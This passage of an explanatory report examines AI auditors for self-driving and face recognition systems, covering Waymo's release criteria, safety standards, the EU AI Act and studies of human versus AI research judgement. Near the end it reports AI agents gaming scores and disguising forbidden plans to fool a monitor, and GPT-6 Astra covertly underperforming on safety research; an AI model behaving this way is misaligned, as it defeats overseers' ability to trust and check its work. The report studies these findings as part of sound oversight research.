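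The requirement of 95% of frames is less strict than it looks. If misses were independent, a car would almost never miss a sign in ten frames in a row. But a detector would also meet the requirement if it detected 19 signs in every frame where they appeared and always missed a twentieth, perhaps because of graffiti. An AI auditor that searches for groups of failures could find this pattern, which the average doesn't show.

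In the example, the collection had too few pictures of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog. They check a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. People who did not develop the detector assemble a separate set of pictures for the final tests, including altered ones where real pictures can't be obtained.

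In these tests, the detector reaches the required score only up to a haze level of 0.5. The developers would have to report that limit to the team responsible for the whole car, and that team could decide that the car may not drive in thicker fog. The team would also have to justify this exclusion. In its scope, UL 4600 (UL, 2023) gives the example of a car that isn't meant to drive in snow. Its maker must still show that the risk is acceptable if snow falls unexpectedly during a trip.

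The agreed number of missed signs that the example starts from may be the hardest part to justify. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the underlying specification, ISO/PAS 8800, for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into testable targets for the AI component. It argues that this assumption is wrong for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. Without such a target, even a precise failure rate doesn't show whether a detector is good enough.

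### Waymo's twelve release criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes the criteria the company uses to make this decision. Waymo's summary, *Safe to Deploy*, published in June 2025, states that the company applies these criteria before making safety-relevant software updates, expanding into new areas or introducing new vehicles.

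| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how serious the consequences would be |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a measurable check for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a model of human behaviour in conflicts that others start |
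| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road compliance | Scores in set scenarios and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Coverage of scenarios that could cause severe injuries, and how often new ones appear |
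| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each bug |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether teams resolve them on time |
| Field safety | New sources of harm in the operating fleet |

Simulation and automated judging could contribute to several of these, particularly collision avoidance, predicted collisions and compliance with traffic rules. To predict collisions, Waymo combines real events with simulations of what would have happened if the car had continued driving itself or somebody had acted differently. After an update, it also uses data from earlier releases where they are still relevant.

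Testers can use the rate at which new kinds of failure appear to help estimate what they have missed. If a tester runs n random scenes and sees k kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next scene contains a new kind is roughly k/n. With 12 such kinds in 10,000 scenes, that chance is about 0.12%. Like the 3/n limit, this estimate applies only to scenes from the same source.

Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion is enough on its own, and that nobody can yet add up all the risks numerically. The specialist in charge of each method reports on the release, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. They set targets in advance, but the paper doesn't include them, so outsiders can't check whether a particular release met them.

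The board also decides where the new version may drive, how quickly it reaches the fleet and how many miles it may cover. Modest evidence is more useful when these limits are tight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a version has driven 3 million representative test miles without injuring anyone. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as one injury per million miles, which may be too high for a whole fleet. If the board limits the first stage to 200,000 miles, the expected number of injuries is at most 0.2. If that stage is also free of injuries, its miles add to the evidence for the next one.

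A gradual rollout helps only if monitoring detects the fault in time. The release that led to Waymo's school bus recall had reached most of the company's fleet about a week before the first known event.

### Outside reviews

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and checked how Waymo makes claims and gathers evidence. They found that the programme followed an industry guideline and the international standard for assurance arguments, ISO 15026-2. The findings are evidence that Waymo has a sound process for arguing about safety. The auditors did not test the driving, and in the same month Waymo was installing its fix for the school bus fault.

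In June 2026, the engineering firm Edge Case announced its review of Aurora's safety case. Over three months, it had examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of the claims, comparing them with UL 4600, other industry standards and safety elements published by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. It called the case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

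Edge Case also announced it had confirmed that Aurora's safety claims "are backed by hard facts". But it examined only a sample of the claims, which can't establish this for all of them. Even if a reviewer drew 60 claims at random and found good evidence for every one, up to 5% of the remaining claims could still lack it. Edge Case chose which claims to examine, and it didn't publish how many it examined or any weaknesses it found. The trade press article *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* describes the sample as representative, but Edge Case's announcement doesn't.

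Aurora hired Edge Case for the review, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case disclosed this link and stated that he has no part in selecting projects or in reviewing or influencing reports. Readers can take the link into account, but the two firms are still not independent of each other. A full report with the sampled claims and any objections would support the conclusion better than the disclosure does.

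### Standards for automated driving

Several standards set out what such a case should cover. The older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. A detector that relies on crosswalks falls under ISO 21448 because nothing in it has broken. That standard allows simulation as one source of evidence but doesn't require tests by an AI auditor.

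*Risk Management Core* (2023) draws on the standard to argue that developers need explicit criteria for what counts as unreasonable risk, because a vehicle in open traffic carries some risk even when it behaves as specified.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI components. It covers comparing virtual and physical tests, confidence in software tools, and regularly re-evaluating the safety argument after release. But it excludes specific guidelines for "software tools that use AI methods". Developers can therefore use AI-generated evidence, as Hawkins does, but it gives them no detailed rules for checking an AI auditor.

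UL 4600 is written for vehicles that drive without human supervision. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for higher levels of automation, and uses UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 to address what they leave out. UL 4600 allows different kinds of evidence. Its scope includes errors in simulation models, biased test data, checks on tools, and software updates, so a company that relies on generated images has to address the generator's errors. UL describes its requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient", and leaves others to decide how much risk society should accept.

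European approval rules are more directly binding. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as a baseline. The EU regulation accepts virtual tests if the manufacturer shows that its simulation tools are credible, but it doesn't require AI-generated scenes.

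### Biometric testing and the EU AI Act

For face recognition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024), part 10 of the ISO/IEC 19795 series, sets out how to measure and report differences between demographic groups. It covers the choice of threshold, sample size and uncertainty. One measure, for comparing more than two groups, divides the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the rates. At a threshold of 0.80, the police algorithm's false positive rates were 0.04% for white, 4.0% for Asian and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The highest rate is about 5.7 times their geometric mean of 0.96%.

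At 0.85, the white volunteers had no false matches, which makes the geometric mean zero and the measure undefined. An observed rate of zero doesn't mean the true rate is zero, so a tester should also report the 3/n limit for the group.

The standard offers no guidance on what causes the differences, a question that edited faces can help answer. Neither its introduction nor its table of contents mentions generated faces. The standard also requires testers to know the demographic characteristics of the population of interest, which they can't learn from a set of invented people.

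The EU's AI Act treats face recognition and cars very differently. It lists remote biometric identification, such as searching a police database for a face from a security camera, as a high-risk use. Providers will have to meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July 2026 amendments, gives the new starting date as 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if a provider substantially modifies them after that date. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

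Most of these obligations do not apply directly to cars. The Act lists vehicle approval law in section B of its first annex, and only a few of its articles apply directly to products covered by that section. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains this arrangement for machinery, which the amendments moved to the same section. Future vehicle rules are to apply the Act's detailed requirements to cars. The 2 August 2028 deadline for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices therefore does not apply to self-driving cars.

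The Act doesn't require an AI auditor for either technology. According to Cuatrecasas, a new article of the Act allows companies to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only when this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not achieve the purpose. The article doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

The results of Borsukiewicz and colleagues imply that error rates measured on generated faces can be off by more than the gaps between groups that an auditor needs to measure, so a face recognition provider may often be able to show that synthetic data are not enough. Generated faces could still help the provider find a likely cause before it asks to use real ones.

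### US and UK rules on automated vehicles

US federal law has long relied on manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet safety standards. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, but it has traditionally not approved a car's driving software before release. NHTSA's safety elements for automated driving, which Edge Case used in the Aurora review, began as voluntary guidance. They don't require an AI auditor or rule one out. States can also require permits, and California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

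Under the approval scheme created by Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The government must judge this by taking into account a statement of safety principles. Those principles must aim to ensure both that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that they make the roads safer overall. As of June 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027. The Act doesn't mention AI-generated evidence and leaves detailed approval requirements to regulations.

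## Arguments for and against relying on AI auditors, and the part left to human scientists

The law leaves companies largely free to decide how much of an audit to hand over to AI. Even the developers of these tools don't want to hand over all of it. Rott Shaham and colleagues intend MAIA to supplement human oversight, and Li and colleagues leave judgments about harm to SAIA's users. People disagree about how much they can safely delegate and how much they have to check afterwards.

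### What AI auditors offer

An AI auditor can run far more tests than a team of people. This matters because many failures affect only a small group or need an unusual combination of conditions. At about $3 each, a thousand SAIA investigations would cost about $3,000, but a person would still have to check the reports. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid AI safety researchers $150 an hour in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. If checking each report took half an hour at that rate, the checking would cost $75,000, or 25 times as much as the investigations. A team would then gain more from an auditor with fewer false findings than from one that runs more tests.

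A cheap audit can also be rerun on every software release, which can help catch faults introduced by an update, such as Waymo's school bus fault. But this works only if at least one test triggers the new fault.

AI may also find failures that nobody thought to look for. The best evidence is SAIA's finding that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, which Li and colleagues say nobody had reported before. But people notice things that the software misses. When Yan and colleagues had practitioners examine a person detector with VISLIX, one of them saw a dense patch of errors that the clustering program had not marked as a slice. Many of the pictures in it showed people with horses, and the detector's precision there was only 0.32. The practitioner would probably not have thought of horses, though, without the program's plot of the errors.

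Outsiders may have the most to gain from AI auditors. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that most public data on the safety of language models comes from developers' own tests. Small groups have audited face software by hand. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), for example, tested services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. An AI auditor could assemble and run such a test much faster.

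However, outsiders need access as well as money. IBM removed face recognition from its public service in 2019, after *Gender Shades* had tested its software. Another company, Kairos, put its service behind an expensive paywall after a follow-up audit. Cheaper auditing doesn't help when a company restricts access like this, though a law guaranteeing access would.

Generated faces could also reduce the privacy risk that audits pose to the people they are meant to protect. Raji and colleagues took their pictures from a collection that was 82% white and 7% Black. To get equal groups, they had to use a larger share of the pictures of Black people, which put Black people's privacy at greater risk. The researchers said a Black celebrity's picture was twice as likely to be chosen as a white celebrity's, but their own counts imply it was about 11 times as likely. An auditor who generates faces doesn't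 have to expose anyone in this way, but the generator learned from photographs of real people, and error rates on generated faces can differ greatly from those on real ones.

### Objections and replies

A clean audit report can create false confidence if readers take "no faults found" to mean "no faults". Raji and colleagues argue that an audit should "expose blind spots rather than validate performance". In their view, an audit can justify stopping a release but can't by itself justify going ahead with one.

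Defenders of AI auditors can reply that a clean report from human testers carries the same danger, and that a team without an AI auditor has fewer tests. They can also measure an AI auditor's detection rate on hundreds of models with planted faults, which few companies could afford to do with human auditors. The reply works only if the company publishes that rate next to the clean result. Raji and colleagues are right about any single benchmark, but their rule can't apply to all the evidence together, because then no amount of testing could support a release.

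Another objection is that developers can tune a system to pass an audit they know about. Raji and colleagues divided the celebrities in their study into four groups, darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men, and compared the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. Earlier audits had publicized Microsoft's and Amazon's errors in classifying gender, and both companies had since released new versions, but no public audit had covered Clarifai.

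| Service | Gap in gender classification | Gap in age estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed the gap that auditors had measured, but a large gap remained in age estimation, which those audits had not covered. This pattern fits the objection, although three companies are too few to establish the cause and age may be harder to estimate. Developers can also cheat easily when the test pictures are public, by adding them to the training data.

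One reply is that fixing the audited fault still helps the people it affected. Newly generated pictures also make memorising the test impossible, but a developer can still work only on the tasks that it expects the auditor to test. The audit therefore has to cover several tasks and penalise neglect of any of them. Chen and colleagues faced the same problem when they had AI agents train language models to behave better. For each benchmark they computed

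closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline),

where the baseline is the score before training. They then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n fractions and takes the nth root. If a face service closed 90% of the distance to a perfect score on gender and none of it on age, an ordinary average would give it 45%, but the geometric mean would be zero.

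Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents until the end. Training against several visible benchmarks improved results on the hidden one, whereas training against only one visible benchmark gave results that did not generalise. This supports the objection to narrow audits, but it also suggests that tuning a system to pass is much harder when the audit is varied and partly hidden.

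A company's own auditor isn't independent, whether it is a person or an AI. The company chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what to publish. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final configuration, so outsiders had to rely on the company's statement.

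The best defence of internal audits is that companies have access that outsiders usually lack. A company could also let outsiders check its AI auditor's work by handing over the logs, which contain every program the auditor ran. Committing to a plan in advance would also help. Chen and colleagues made each agent write up its method before it saw any results, then locked the text. A carmaker could similarly deposit its audit plan with a regulator. It could then no longer quietly drop a test with an embarrassing result, but it could still choose a plan that was easy to pass.

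Outside auditors can have ties to the companies they evaluate. Gray Swan, the start-up behind the tracker that iAfrica describes, says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 safety benchmarks developed with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

Finally, an audit of accuracy doesn't settle whether anyone should use the system at all. Software that sorts faces into male and female excludes non-binary people even when it makes no errors by its own standard. An audit that presses companies to do this task more accurately may make the task itself seem acceptable. Police could also use a face search to track people at a protest, even if its error rates were equal for every group. Raji and colleagues were responding to bills and policy proposals in the United States that would have permitted face recognition only if it did well in audits.

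One reply is that this is an objection to how lawmakers use audits. A legislature considering a ban still benefits from knowing the error rates, and it need not treat accuracy as sufficient reason to allow the use. This seems right, but while engineers can measure the error rates, with or without AI, the decision to allow the use belongs to people who answer to the public.

### What people do at each stage

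Before testing starts, somebody has to choose which groups to check for failures. Raji and colleagues balanced their pictures by gender and skin tone, but included no children, and the lighter-skinned women were nine years younger on average than the darker-skinned men. The researchers also point out that face software had locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts, while public audits concentrated on skin tone and two genders. A language model can suggest groups to test, including some the engineers forgot. But somebody has to supply the information about who will use the product, and the people who have been locked out may be the only ones who have it.

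Once the auditor reports that a model relies on a particular cue, somebody has to decide whether that is harmful, which depends on the use as much as on the model. CLIP's tendency to recognise teachers by their classrooms might do no harm in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it would matter a great deal if a school used the same model to decide which adults to let in. An AI auditor could draft this judgement from a description of the intended use, but the school would still have to decide which mistakes it can accept.

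Surprising findings also need a check on real pictures, which can be partly automated. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) used a method that would suit most audits. They took a written claim, such as "the model misses stop signs in snow", and had CLIP rank existing photographs by how well they matched it. They looked through the top of the list, kept up to 40 pictures that fitted the claim, and compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical pictures of the same object. If the model finds about 70% of the objects, the difference between the two accuracies has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points from chance alone. Such a check can usually confirm a drop of 20 points or more, but not one of 5.

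Weighing one kind of error against another is harder to delegate to an AI auditor. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police face search, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed 25 false candidate lists per 1,000 searches for people not in the database, and lost 16 correct matches per 1,000 searches for people in it. If police run equal numbers of both kinds of search, the higher threshold is better unless a missed match does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a false list. A program can calculate that ratio, but whether letting a burglar go free is that much worse than putting an innocent person on a list of suspects is a moral question, which people should answer in public.

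The last part left to people is deciding whether to release the system and taking responsibility for that decision. A regulator can fine a company or question its managers, but it can't do either to an AI auditor. If managers could defend a bad release by saying the auditor had approved it, they would have less reason to check the auditor's work.

### How well people work with audit tools

This division of labour works only if people do their part well. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) gave a tool called AdaVision to 40 people with training in machine learning or a related field. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and the tool fetches matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user marks the ones the tested model gets wrong. The tool then looks for similar pictures, and GPT-3 suggests further conditions to try.

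Each participant spent 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and the same amount of time with a simpler version that only searched for the typed words. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of the 40 participants found at least two groups of failures with AdaVision, but only one did with the simpler version. For example, they found that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

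Most of the failure groups that people found were real. When Gao and colleagues trained an image classifier further on the failures, its accuracy on new pictures from the same groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. But the simpler version of the tool could also search the five billion pictures, so the study measures how much the tool's suggestions helped, not how people do without any tool.

AdaVision lets its users test an idea as soon as they have it. Slice discovery programs usually present finished groups of errors and leave people to interpret them. The results for this approach are less encouraging. Johnson and colleagues showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 pictures on which a detector often failed to find an object, such as a giraffe or a pair of skis. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and some were random errors. The students had to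 describe where the detector did badly. A description counted as correct if the detector's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on new pictures that fitted it.

| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The figures also leave out a quarter of the descriptions, because the researchers couldn't find at least 15 test pictures for each. With the better program, about one description in four was wrong, and a company that acted on a wrong one would have collected new training pictures to fix a problem its system didn't have.

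Descriptions that fitted most of the pictures in a group were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the programs look for errors that resemble each other, so they may pick out the few pictures of snowy stop signs that the detector missed and leave out the many it found. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from the two programs.

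An engineer who trusts a tidy set of pictures risks over-reliance, which means accepting automated advice without enough checking. The AdaVision tool can encourage this because it predicts which pictures the tested model handled correctly, so that users can skip them once the predictions "seem accurate enough". If it wrongly labels a failure as a success, a user who skips that picture will miss the failure.

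Experience gives some protection against over-reliance. The practitioners who tried VISLIX had nearly seven years' experience on average, and two of them complained that its explanations could be superficial and miss the specific cause. But the practitioners judged the explanations by reading them and looking at the pictures, the same method that misled the students. Over-reliance also happens in real use, as when UK police officers trusted face search results too much.

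None of these studies gave people false findings on purpose to see how many they would accept, so they don't measure over-reliance directly. A company could test its own engineers this way by mixing 20 invented findings into an auditor's report, each with pictures that seem to support it, and revealing them before anyone acts on them. If the engineers approve eight of the 20, their review lets through 40% of false findings of this kind. As a remedy, Johnson and colleagues suggest showing users pictures that contradict their idea, which AI could provide. For the stop signs, these would be pictures of snowy signs that the detector found.

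### How well AI does the scientists' part

These human mistakes raise the question of whether AI could also take over more of the work reserved for people. The best evidence comes from research on language models, not from audits of cars or face recognition.

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could correct ten known failures in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and shared the result with the others. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a hidden benchmark.

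For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these failures wrote down 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents' score is the best of about 150 tries, and the agents could learn from their results, while the people had one attempt and ran no experiments. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

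That proposal would also suit audits of vision models. Agents could try hundreds of ways to make a carmaker's detector better at finding people away from crosswalks, but only once the carmaker has a reliable test of this. In the researchers' experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so the most important human contribution was deciding what to measure.

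The agents also needed supervision. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the program reviewing it would approve it. The monitor that looked for cheating used the same model as the agents, so it may have missed some.

AI now also does well at designing experiments when somebody else has set the problem, which is the kind of job SAIA does. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and had a separate AI write the code, so the results depended only on how well the models chose and interpreted experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each problem (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing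 time to reach the same score.

Models do worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then tested whether models could tell which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers agreed on an estimated 77%.

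With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance. The human figure is also an estimate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher. On the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both, agreement was 83%. The benchmark contains only clear cases, in which a researcher felt confident after a discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart out of five. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed 53% of the time, hardly more than chance.

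Each proposal answered a question, and the models tended to favour whichever proposal answered it more directly, even though their instructions told them not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, models did 17 percentage points better when Baig and colleagues removed the question. This mistake matters for audits because an AI that reviews audit plans might likewise prefer the plan that most closely follows its instructions. If a manager asks for a test of pedestrians in rain, the AI may approve a thorough plan for rain without pointing out that the detector has the most trouble with children.

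Studies in other fields have found similar results. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had models write proposals from the research literature available in 2025 and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches.

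However, TASTE and *IdeaTaste* both treat human choices as the right answer. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. The low scores are a reason not to let current models choose an audit's questions on their own, but they don't show that people choose well.

A model may also behave differently when a task appears to be safety work. An OpenAI report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* found that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the requirements in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities work. A company that uses a language model as an auditor should therefore test it on planted faults, using the same instructions as in real audits.

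Audits of vision models allow a better test of judgement than TASTE, because testers can find out which plan was right. A carmaker could ask experienced testers and several models to choose between pairs of audit plans for a pedestrian detector, then carry out both plans and count the failures from each that are confirmed on real pictures. The result would show whether the models or the testers chose better, without assuming that the testers were right.
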